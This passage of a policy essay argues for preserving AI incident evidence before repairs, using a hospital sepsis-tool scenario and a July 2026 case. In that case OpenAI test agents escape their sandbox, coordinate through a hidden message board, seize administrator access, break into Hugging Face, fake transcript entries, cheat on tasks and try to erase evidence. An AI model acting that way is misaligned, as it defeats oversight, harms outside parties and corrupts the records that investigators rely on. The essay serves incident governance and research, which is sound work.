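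If the hospital were in England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body might take the case. It has had statutory powers since October 2023, investigates without assigning blame, and protects what staff tell it. It knows hospitals well but would need outside help with a language model. Its independence is also in question. Aviation law rightly keeps investigators separate from regulators, but a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended in July 2025 that the body move into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals.

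A general AI investigator could cover every sector. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, drawing on the example of the NTSB. More recent proposals, including those of Ezell and colleagues and of METR, focus more on the access investigators need than on a new agency. They usefully specify an investigator's work, but a company that agrees to give access can also withdraw it, and only a legal power could stop the company from deleting the model before investigators examine it.

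The US Cyber Safety Review Board is a discouraging precedent. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, modeled on the NTSB, with members from government and industry, but it had no power to compel companies to give evidence. Its 2024 report on a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service found that the company still didn't know how the intruders had obtained a crucial signing key. Microsoft had earlier said it lacked the relevant logs because of its retention policies. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. A lasting AI investigator would need to be established by statute, with protected funding and the power to demand evidence before logs are deleted.

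The authority would probably also need help from the company under investigation. The NTSB makes manufacturers and airlines formal parties to its investigations because their engineers know the equipment best. The authority would need an AI provider's engineers just as much, but they would have a conflict of interest when their own decisions may have caused the failure. The authority could let them explain the system and run tests while its own staff held the evidence and wrote the findings.

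### How long can an authority take?

Delay is the most serious objection to requiring permission for a repair. MSHA has up to 24 hours to begin an investigation after a mine operator notifies it. Suppose 200 hospitals have switched off the sepsis tool and an AI authority also takes 24 hours to answer the provider. In the invented figures used earlier, hand screening misses three more patients a day in each hospital than the repaired tool would, so the wait would mean 600 more missed patients.

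Companies will also complain that orders go too far. In another case before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the mine operator JWR argued that the effect of MSHA's order was "grossly disproportionate to the scope of the problem". Companies can be expected to argue this, but they will sometimes be right, and an authority that risks criticism only for releasing a system too early has little reason to hurry. To limit this problem, Annex 13 provides that another country's request to keep an aircraft undisturbed shouldn't unduly delay the aircraft's return to service.

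The EU's two-week limit on waiting for judicial agreement could be a model for AI incidents, though an AI authority would have to answer much faster. The provider could send the authority a description of the repair, a hash of the faulty version and proof that a complete copy works. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to notify the authority, but not to keep a copy. If the authority didn't object within an hour, the provider could go ahead. If people would die during that hour, the provider could repair the system immediately and justify the decision afterwards, as the accident rules already allow.

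This arrangement also reduces the burden on a small authority. Staff would need to act within the hour only if the copy looked incomplete or the proposed repair looked dangerous. They could decide later whether to investigate, a choice EU aviation authorities also have for less serious incidents. If they chose not to, they could release the copy.

### Secrecy

Providers will worry about handing their weights to the authority, especially if it stores models from several companies, which would attract spies and thieves. The authority could instead leave an encrypted copy on the provider's premises and hold the key itself. The provider could still destroy the file, but not secretly, and it couldn't claim that the loss was part of the repair.

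The public worries that a closed investigation will protect the company. The EU aviation regulation binds investigators to professional secrecy but requires them to publish a final report and, until then, an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. The manufacturer can comment on a draft of the report before publication. The NTSB does not allow lawyers for people claiming damages to be parties to its investigations, so a family can wait a year for an explanation while the company follows the investigation as a party. Under the EU's new product liability rules, the family of a patient who died would normally still have about two years to sue when the report came out. They would need the provider to have kept the model until then.

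## How the conflict played out in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had to stop the agents, repair its own servers and work out what had happened, but much of the evidence was on the servers that needed repair. The company made repairs in two rounds, two weeks apart, and was more careful with the evidence the second time.

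In one way, OpenAI had an easier choice than the hospital with the faulty sepsis tool, because no patients depended on its tests and it could suspend them with little effect on anyone else. But some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own records, which the sepsis tool doesn't do.

In August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the incident, and Wijk and colleagues published a detailed independent investigation. METR carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

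### The first repair lasted two days

OpenAI's agents could install software from an internal package server. They also left notes for one another there, which OpenAI hadn't intended. OpenAI dates the first file that an agent left on the server to 20 April and the first message to 12 May, when an agent asked others for a file it needed.

OpenAI's staff missed several chances to recognise the danger. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, responders following up a security alert saw that agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server out, and on 5 July responders found signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

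That day OpenAI took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It had a rebuilt server running less than six hours after it opened a security incident. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the switch to the rebuilt server erased every message on the old board. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and none of the board's messages from the ten days before the rebuild.

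The two accounts are consistent if the new server started with an empty board while the old messages stayed in the saved storage. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened. It quotes a message from 12 May, so some records from before the rebuild survive, though the quotation could come from an agent's transcript. OpenAI assured the investigators that they had missed no critical steps from late June and early July, but the investigators couldn't verify this.

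The repair fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and the rebuilt server rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the server came online, agents reached the public internet. They had a new message board by that afternoon, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

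OpenAI had repaired the server, but much of the cause lay in the model and its tasks. The main model had trained while agents were using the old board, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. Erasing the messages did not change the model's weights. The tasks contributed because agents that couldn't solve them looked for ways to cheat. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On 7 July the same model started running on the same benchmark again.

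According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered at the time of the decision to restart. Some of their colleagues had known about the board for weeks, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain the decision.

### What OpenAI saved during the second repair

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

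On 19 July a monitoring alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems, where agents were again gaining control of servers. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They also found an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files. The files were publicly accessible, so OpenAI had good reason to delete them quickly. Instead it used "a controlled process to preserve and remove" them, according to its report.

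The preserved files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported this, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Within about a day of the alert, the two companies had good evidence that they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face might have made the connection without the files, because it had the server's name, but the files gave OpenAI a reason to contact Hugging Face.

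According to OpenAI, responders also disabled 311 sections of the package server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI's report doesn't mention anyone copying the compromised machines' disks or memory before the wipe. If nobody did, any evidence that existed only there is gone.

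OpenAI copied the new message board on 20 July. The copy contains about 1.2 million entries that agents left for one another, many of them fragments of larger files. But agents had first gained administrator access to the rebuilt server on 13 July, so they could have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, but can't rule it out. OpenAI's timeline also records that some temporary machines and disks created by agents were deleted 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests. It doesn't identify who deleted them, but if the agents did, they destroyed evidence before any human could save it.

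Leaving the live server alone would have been worse, because the evidence on it was also a set of tools that other agents could use. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server and used them to regain administrator access. Somebody had to move the evidence to a place that later agents couldn't reach.

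### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation on 29 July, eight days after it told the public about the incident. The plan was for one short visit. In the end, Wijk and colleagues made three visits, because the records they received at first were far from complete:

| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | Share of the relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|
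| 29 to 31 July | About 280 | Unknown at the time |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |

For the first two visits, OpenAI selected transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested that selection by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. They reported the gap, and OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen with a much simpler search.

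The fuller set of records changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that the agents' transcripts contained faked tool calls. An earlier scan for deception had missed them. OpenAI had kept the evidence all along, but outsiders who saw only the first selection could have reported that the records were sound.

The final set still had gaps. When the investigators repeated their test with another 100 messages, they could match 99 to an agent, but many transcripts lacked part of what the agent had done. Some ended too early, and others had lost entries to container resets, which erased the records of an estimated 3% to 4% of the agents' activity. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

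Several agents tried to trigger a reset to erase evidence that they had cheated to get an answer. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. The investigators found no sign that any of them had succeeded by 13 July, though a successful attempt would have erased some of its own traces. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, unless the graders and monitors use a different record.

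Reading the evidence cost far more than storing it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. This took about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. They made many mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. The investigators didn't catch them lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had happened. A court or regulator that receives a complete archive of a large incident will face the same problem, and probably won't be given free computing.

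### Keeping a model without letting anyone run it

OpenAI kept the main model but restricted access to it. The company says it shut down all known work with that family of models by 23 July and locked down the weights, then found and shut down one more checkpoint on 29 July. It moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their usual locations and began changing the encryption keys.

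Because almost nobody could open the model, an engineer couldn't casually overwrite it, but the investigators couldn't run experiments on it either. They could only read records of the actions of about 1,000 of its agents during one week in July. They couldn't give the model a solvable task to see whether it still attacked other systems, or remove the message board to see how far a single agent would go.

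OpenAI had a serious reason for caution. The agents had already left an environment that the company considered isolated, so in late July a promise to run the model safely for investigators would have been hard to trust. OpenAI could probably now build a test machine with no network connection, but it isn't publicly known whether the company has let anyone use the model that way since August.

The restriction makes one of OpenAI's more reassuring results hard to interpret. After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model tries to break into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions that OpenAI's products normally use reduced such attempts more than a hundredfold. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had stopped all use of the main model by 25 July, so the result may well come from another model, though this is conjecture.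 If it does, nobody has shown that these safeguards would have restrained the model that did most of the damage.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions that are hardest to answer without a working model or its training data: how the behaviour arose, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether the planned fixes would work. OpenAI studied the first question itself by reviewing millions of training and test records, and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had increased during training. That finding is plausible and unflattering to the company, but no outsider has checked it.

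### What the states demanded

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of material. These included everything related to the unreleased model, earlier intrusions by its agents, and safety concerns about its tests. They warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to court sanctions for destroying evidence. The letter arrived four weeks after the first rebuild and two weeks after the second began, too late to save anything those repairs had already destroyed.

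The letter also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it had shown it could run them safely. Stopping tests is normally compatible with preserving evidence, as when a hospital suspends a faulty tool. But here, the best way to learn why the model attacked Hugging Face may be to give it similar tasks again, and the request, read literally, would stop that experiment too. An exception for supervised investigations would have avoided this conflict.

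OpenAI continued to make repairs after the letter. In August it announced that it would slow new model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Each system OpenAI replaces may hold some of the material that the attorneys general want.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, dated 20 August, gave OpenAI until 14 September to produce documents, including all materials on the unreleased model. It forbids OpenAI to destroy relevant documents and requires immediate notice of any loss. For each relevant document that no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. If the old board's messages are gone, this instruction could force the company to account for them, whether or not anyone meant to hide them.

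The subpoena is much better suited to emails than to models. It requests most documents as page images at 300 dots per inch, on a CD, a DVD or an external hard drive, which wouldn't be a useful way to deliver model weights. The most relevant instruction covers proprietary databases, which OpenAI must deliver with their original functionality intact. A similar instruction for models would need to cover the serving software and enough computing power to run them. Neither the letter nor the subpoena expressly asks OpenAI to let anyone run the model.

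The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before it. Many of those signs date from before the 6 July rebuild, and the outside investigators saw only one transcript from that period. The storage that OpenAI saved on 5 July may therefore matter more in court than it did to the investigators.

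The state and the company also give different accounts of how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. The alert of 19 July and the files from the outside storage account should help a court settle this, if OpenAI can show that nobody has changed them.

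Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order could require OpenAI to alter systems that are still evidence in the case, so it should also require the company to copy them first.

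### What each position would have changed

A rule against altering anything before an examination would have kept the package server offline and the tests suspended after 5 July. The break-in couldn't have happened as it did, because the agents that carried it out came from tests OpenAI started on or after 7 July. An examination might not have led to a better decision about restarting, since responders had seen the message board in June and let the agents continue, and an examiner might also have treated it as a curiosity. Still, OpenAI would have lost only research time by waiting, which makes this the strongest example so far for suspending a system until somebody understands it.

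The first rebuild does little to support the case for immediate repair, because it was quick and left the main causes in place. Supporters of immediate repair could fairly reply that OpenAI's worst mistakes were letting the agents continue on 27 June and restarting them on 7 July, neither of which was a repair. They were plainly right about 19 July, when agents were taking control of more systems by the hour and preserving evidence could not justify letting them continue. Hugging Face was also right to cut off the agents' access on 13 July without waiting to learn who had sent them.

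OpenAI came closest to copying the evidence and then repairing the system. It saved the old server's storage before the first rebuild, and the outside files and message board during the second. An automatic hourly copy of the board, kept in storage that agents couldn't reach, would have removed most of the doubt about later tampering. But a copy alone wouldn't have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had the old server's storage on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. Someone needed to read the copy before the restart. A full analysis would have taken weeks, but spending an afternoon reading the board's messages might have given OpenAI enough reason to postpone the restart, though this is also conjecture.

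An investigating authority would probably not have known about the events of 5 July, because the known damage was still inside one company and most accident rules apply only after serious harm or a listed type of near miss. If OpenAI had needed permission to restart, an official might have asked why its agents were leaving each other notes, or might have accepted, as OpenAI did, that a patched server was safe.

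The benefit of an authority is clearer after 20 July. OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, which ended on 13 July and left out the later attack on its own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators said it hadn't redacted anything important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, when editing the report, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. An authority with legal powers wouldn't need an invitation. It could also have ordered OpenAI to run the main model under supervision, but it would have had to find a safe place to do so.

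OpenAI has since changed some of its rules. Staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule would have reversed the advice of 27 June. OpenAI also plans to specify who decides when to isolate a system and who approves its return to use, but its list of decisions doesn't include who must copy the evidence before a rebuild begins.

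## What a deployer should do

OpenAI could save its package server's storage in July 2026 because it owned the server. Most organisations that use AI own much less of the system they rely on. The hospital with the faulty sepsis tool might run the whole tool in its own server room, or it might only have an account with the company that hosts it. Its options when the doctor notices the missed cases depend on that arrangement.

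### Three ways to use a model

| | Runs the model on its own servers | Customises a model that a supplier hosts | Only calls a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital can save | Weights, program, settings, documents, memory and every log | System prompt, settings, documents, its own fine-tuning data, requests, answers and tool calls | Requests, answers, the version name that the supplier reports, and its own documents |
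| What only another company can save | Training data and training records | The weights, the serving software and the supplier's logs | The same, plus any prompt or settings that the supplier adds |
| How long the supplier's record of requests lasts | There isn't one | Often 30 days or less, and sometimes only for flagged requests | The same |

Investigators' level of access to the model limits what they can find out later. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, investigators with full access can compare the faulty weights directly with the old ones and examine the model's internal activity. If they can see only its outputs, they have to settle for a partial reconstruction and probable causes.

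A hospital that runs the model itself has the most evidence, but it may have the only copy. If its engineers overwrite the weights and the developer hasn't kept a copy, nobody can recover them.

Customised models have a similar weakness. On Foundry, Microsoft's AI hosting service, a fine-tuned model is available only to the customer who made it, and that customer can delete it at any time. A hospital administrator tidying up old models could accidentally delete the faulty version.

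### How soon the supplier's copy disappears

Suppliers keep requests mainly to catch misuse. For most of Google's own models, Google Cloud may log a prompt only if its filters flag it as suspicious. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a similar rule for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running other companies' models. A sepsis screening that fails to raise a needed alert doesn't look like misuse, so under these rules the supplier probably has no record of it.

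Anthropic keeps a fuller record for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies a 30-day retention rule even to customers who otherwise have zero retention, because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

| Where the hospital sends its requests | What the supplier keeps by default |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Answers from the Responses interface for 30 days, but normally no stored answers from Chat Completions |
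| Anthropic | Requests and answers for no more than 30 days, with exceptions such as flagged content |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing for many models. For up to 30 days, flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable models |
| Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts to most Google models for up to 90 days. All prompts and responses to models it calls "Advanced AI", such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra, for up to 30 days |
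| Microsoft Foundry | Possibly a sample of flagged requests and answers. Conversations and files that optional features store, which the customer can delete |

By default, Google doesn't log suspicious prompts from customers with a negotiated master agreement, so it may hold less evidence for a large hospital group than for a small clinic. Suppliers may also keep data that customers can't retrieve. AWS's *Data retention* warns that this may happen with some data Bedrock retains for safety review.

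The model can also become unavailable. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. A fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model, although OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity afterwards.

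Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. On 23 November 2026, the company announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. A hospital that discovered an incident in February could no longer test that model through Anthropic's own service. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so the evidence should survive, but the commitment doesn't entitle a customer or a patient's family to run the model.

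### The order of action

Whatever its arrangement, the hospital should normally act in this order:

1. Stop the harm by the most reversible means. If the previous version is still available, send patients to it and leave the faulty one stored but idle. Otherwise, suspend the tool.
2. Switch off automatic deletion and updates, then save the data that will disappear first.
3. Notify the provider, then the authorities. Someone can write these messages while a colleague does the copying.
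4. Ask the provider to repair a separate copy, and run the missed patients through both versions before the repaired one screens anybody.
5. Record every change, including who made it, when and why, and what the old value was.
6. Keep the faulty version until an authority or court releases it. If neither is involved, the hospital's legal department should decide.

The reversible step comes first because it protects patients while losing almost no evidence. Saving short-lived data comes before sending the notices because some of the data lasts only minutes, while the hospital usually has at least a few hours to send a notice. But if the hospital can't copy the weights itself, it should notify the provider immediately, because that is the only way to save them.

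That message should give the dates and request numbers of the missed screenings, and ask the provider to keep the faulty version, stop deleting the relevant logs and describe what the repair will overwrite. Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow for longer retention where the law requires it, so the hospital should cite any legal duty that applies. Anthropic also keeps data associated with customer feedback, including bug reports, for five years, so filing a bug report about each missed patient is an easy precaution, though a poor substitute for a written agreement.

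A deployer may be able to suspend an AI agent without switching it off. In an abstract published by the US standards agency for a meeting on AI incidents (NIST, 2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containing an agent means limiting its authority. For example, an agent that orders blood tests could lose that permission but still read records, which would leave its memory intact for investigators.

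Published guidance differs on whether containment should come first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. Microsoft puts containment before investigation and expects it within the first hour, starting with measures such as blocking inputs known to cause problems. In a separate article on AI incidents, Microsoft gives the rule as "Stop ongoing harm first."

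Microsoft's order, containing the problem before copying evidence, is better when the containment is reversible. Sending patients to another version doesn't damage the faulty one, so making them wait for a copy would gain nothing. The Coalition for Secure AI is right to put copying first if containment would erase something, such as when resetting an agent's memory. Copying first may also make sense during a break-in, because an intruder who notices the response might start deleting evidence.

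The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends holding the post-incident review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident. That timing is sensible because people still remember what happened, but an outside investigation may last much longer, so the hospital shouldn't delete the faulty version just because its own review has ended.

### Who may depart from the order

Any nurse or doctor should be able to suspend the tool, because a mistaken suspension leads to only a few hours of screening by hand. Only one person on each shift should be able to order a repair before the copying is finished.

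In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer carries out the order after consulting the legal team. The sample doesn't cover the harder decision to overwrite a model. It also makes the engineer accountable for the technical investigation, so the engineer could end up investigating their own fix.

Microsoft points out that a commander needn't be the deepest technical expert. In the hospital, the role would suit the senior clinician on duty, who can judge better than an engineer what another hour of missed sepsis might do. Japan's AI safety institute describes AI incidents as a matter of business continuity and management accountability, which also suggests giving the decision to someone who runs the service. The commander should hear from the legal team and whoever is copying the evidence, but neither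 should have a veto while patients are in danger.

A commander who orders an early repair should write down the expected harm, how long the copying would have taken, and what evidence the repair would destroy. A few lines are enough if they are written that night. A court or regulator will find them more convincing than an explanation the hospital prepares a year later.

### When to repair before copying

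The commander should allow a repair before the copying is finished only if the harm expected during the copying outweighs the value of the evidence that the repair would destroy, and only if no reversible step would remove that harm.

The expected harm is fairly easy to estimate:

*expected harm = patients per hour × extra chance of a missed case × hours of copying*

Deployers have to judge how valuable the evidence is, because neither a set of model weights nor a family's interest in knowing why somebody died can be measured in missed cases. Some circumstances clearly make the evidence more valuable. A death makes a lawsuit or an official investigation much more likely. If the cause of the failure is unknown, the repair may not work, and investigators will need the old version to find the cause. If other hospitals use the same system, what investigators learn can protect their patients too.

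Preserving evidence is less valuable when engineers have already reproduced the fault on another copy of the system and traced it to a single setting. Even then, they may have found one cause and missed another, as may have happened with Waymo's cars and school buses.

### The hospital's figures

Suppose the fault is milder than in the earlier examples, and the tool misses one more septic patient per 1,000 screenings than the repaired version would. Nurses screening by hand miss one more per 500. Copying everything takes three hours, in which 50 of the day's 400 patients arrive. The extra missed cases would be:

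| What the hospital does in the meantime | Three-hour copy | One-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the faulty tool running | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| Suspends the tool and screens by hand | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| Sends patients to the previous version | 0 | 0 |

Taking three hours to copy the evidence is a small risk even if the faulty tool keeps running, but waiting a week for investigators would probably harm somebody. Suspending the tool costs twice as much as leaving it on.

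Using the previous version for patients avoids both losses and keeps the faulty version intact. The last row is correct only if the previous version works as well as the repaired one. The hospital should check this using the missed patients' records. The previous version may also have a different fault that the update fixed.

The hospital can also estimate part of the evidence's value. If investigators never find the real cause, the fault may return, and it went unnoticed for ten days last time. Call the length of the copying *T*, the time a repeat would go unnoticed *D*, and the amount by which the evidence lowers the chance of a repeat *p*. If the faulty tool runs during the copying and a repeat would be equally severe, copying first prevents more missed cases than it causes when:

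*p > T ÷ D*

The number of patients and the failure rate cancel out, so the hospital doesn't need to know either. For a three-hour copy, *T ÷ D* is 3 ÷ 240, or 1.25%. Copying is worth the delay if the evidence lowers the chance of another ten-day failure by more than 1.25 percentage points, which seems likely whenever the cause is unknown. For a week's wait, the threshold is 70 percentage points, and hardly any evidence would lower the chance that much.

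If 20 hospitals use the tool, the first can copy its version while the other 19 install the repair. A repeat of the incident would affect all 20, so the threshold for a three-hour copy falls to about 0.06 percentage points.

### If there is no earlier version

The hospital may have no working earlier version to return to. The faulty version might be the first one the hospital received, the provider might have deleted the old version, or the supplier might have retired the model it ran on.

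The deployer should next take another reversible step. It could write down the current alert threshold, then lower it and accept more false alarms for an evening. It could also keep the tool running and have nurses check every patient it clears. The tool and the nurses together should miss fewer patients than either would alone. About 17 patients arrive each hour, so a small team could manage these checks for three hours but perhaps not for a week.

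In the EU, Article 26 will eventually require the hospital to suspend a tool that may present a risk, even when hand screening is worse. On these figures, suspending the tool for three hours adds an average of 0.05 missed cases compared with leaving it on. That increase is tolerable but is a good reason to finish the copying quickly.

Before the repair begins, the engineers usually need to copy only what it will overwrite. If the repair replaces the weights and the threshold, copying those might take half an hour, during which about eight patients arrive. The engineers can copy the documents and logs afterwards, as long as nothing deletes them first.

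Repairing first could still be justified if the system is more dangerous. Suppose that software controlling drug doses treats 400 patients a day and gives one in 50 of them a dangerous overdose. The hospital has no earlier version to restore, no safe limit to impose on doses, and too few staff to set them by hand. Delaying the repair for three hours to copy the weights would expose about one patient to an overdose, and even a half-hour delay would carry about a one-in-six chance of an overdose. The commander should have someone save the settings, which takes a minute, and then order the repair, even if the old weights are lost.

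### Versions and logs to arrange in advance

If the hospital needs an urgent fix at three in the morning, it can use only the versions and logs that already exist. Its provider should keep the previous version ready to run for at least a month after every update, because the sepsis fault took ten days to notice and other faults may take longer.

If the tool depends on a hosted model, the hospital or its provider should request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A name like gpt-5.1-chat-latest suggests the supplier may change the model behind it. Preview models are a poor choice for patient care because OpenAI may retire them within weeks.

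A dated model name doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. Anthropic's newest interface no longer lets customers set the temperature, so they can't reduce the model's randomness when they rerun a case. A hospital can partly make up for this by sending the same few hundred old patient records to each version every month and saving the answers. Investigators will then still have examples of how a model behaved after the supplier retires it.

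The hospital should also keep its own log of every request. Some suppliers have a 30-day record, but the hospital should plan on the assumption that AWS (2026) states about such evidence in slides for an event hosted by NIST: "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." For example, AWS can save every Bedrock request and response to the customer's storage, but this logging is off until the customer enables it, and it covers only one region at a time.

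Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a company blog post, describes a sensible design for an audit log. The program that calls the model assembles the full request, so it can save a copy just before sending it to the model. It also records the tool versions, the settings and whose authority the agent was acting under. The program can add entries to the log but can't read, edit or delete them.

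Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each component, because a filter or parsing code may be at fault. For example, the sepsis model might raise an alert that a later filter discards, and an investigator who had a log of only the final output would wrongly blame the model.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory gradually, so the logs may expire before anybody notices. If the agent can write to its memory, the paper recommends saving the full memory, not just a version number.

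Text is cheap to store. If each screening uses 20,000 tokens at roughly four bytes per token, the hospital produces 32 megabytes of text a day and about 35 gigabytes in three years. Storing three years of text would cost less than a dollar a month at the $25 per terabyte per month assumed earlier for model weights.

Privacy is the harder constraint. Replacing names with codes helps, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. The hospital should therefore also limit who can open the log. It needs to stop staff from pasting patient notes into chatbots through their personal accounts, since it can't log those requests.

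### Contract terms and rehearsals

The Coalition for Secure AI divides security work between providers, which look after the model, and the organisations that use it, which look after prompts, filtering and the detection of incidents. It doesn't assign the preservation of evidence to either side, so a hospital needs to settle this in its contract. The provider should agree to:

- give notice of every update, and let the hospital postpone those that aren't urgent;
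- stop deleting relevant logs and versions within an hour of a written request, at any time of day;
- explain what a repair will overwrite before installing it, except when people are in immediate danger;
- supply the logs, version names and record of changes for the screenings in question;
- let an independent investigator run the faulty version, on the provider's premises if necessary;
- keep that version until the hospital agrees to its deletion;
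- obtain matching promises from any company whose model the tool depends on.

The last term will be the hardest to get. A small provider has little influence over OpenAI or Anthropic, and a single hospital has even less. Hospitals that buy together could ask for more and could favour tools whose provider controls the model weights. Providers have no standard way to disclose evidence, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify as a gap in the field, so for now each customer has to negotiate its own arrangement.

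A hospital that obtains these rights has to use them, because an American court may hold it responsible if logs it could have requested are lost.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with practical drills and regular tests that backups can be restored. A useful drill for the sepsis tool would be to choose a patient from ten days ago and ask the night staff to find the complete request, identify the exact version that processed it, and rerun the request. They should also call the provider's emergency number to see who answers.

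The hospital should time the drill, because the decision rule depends on how long the copying takes, and three hours is only an assumption until the staff test it. If they need nine hours, 150 patients will arrive in the meantime, and the hospital should buy faster storage or automate the copying before a real incident.
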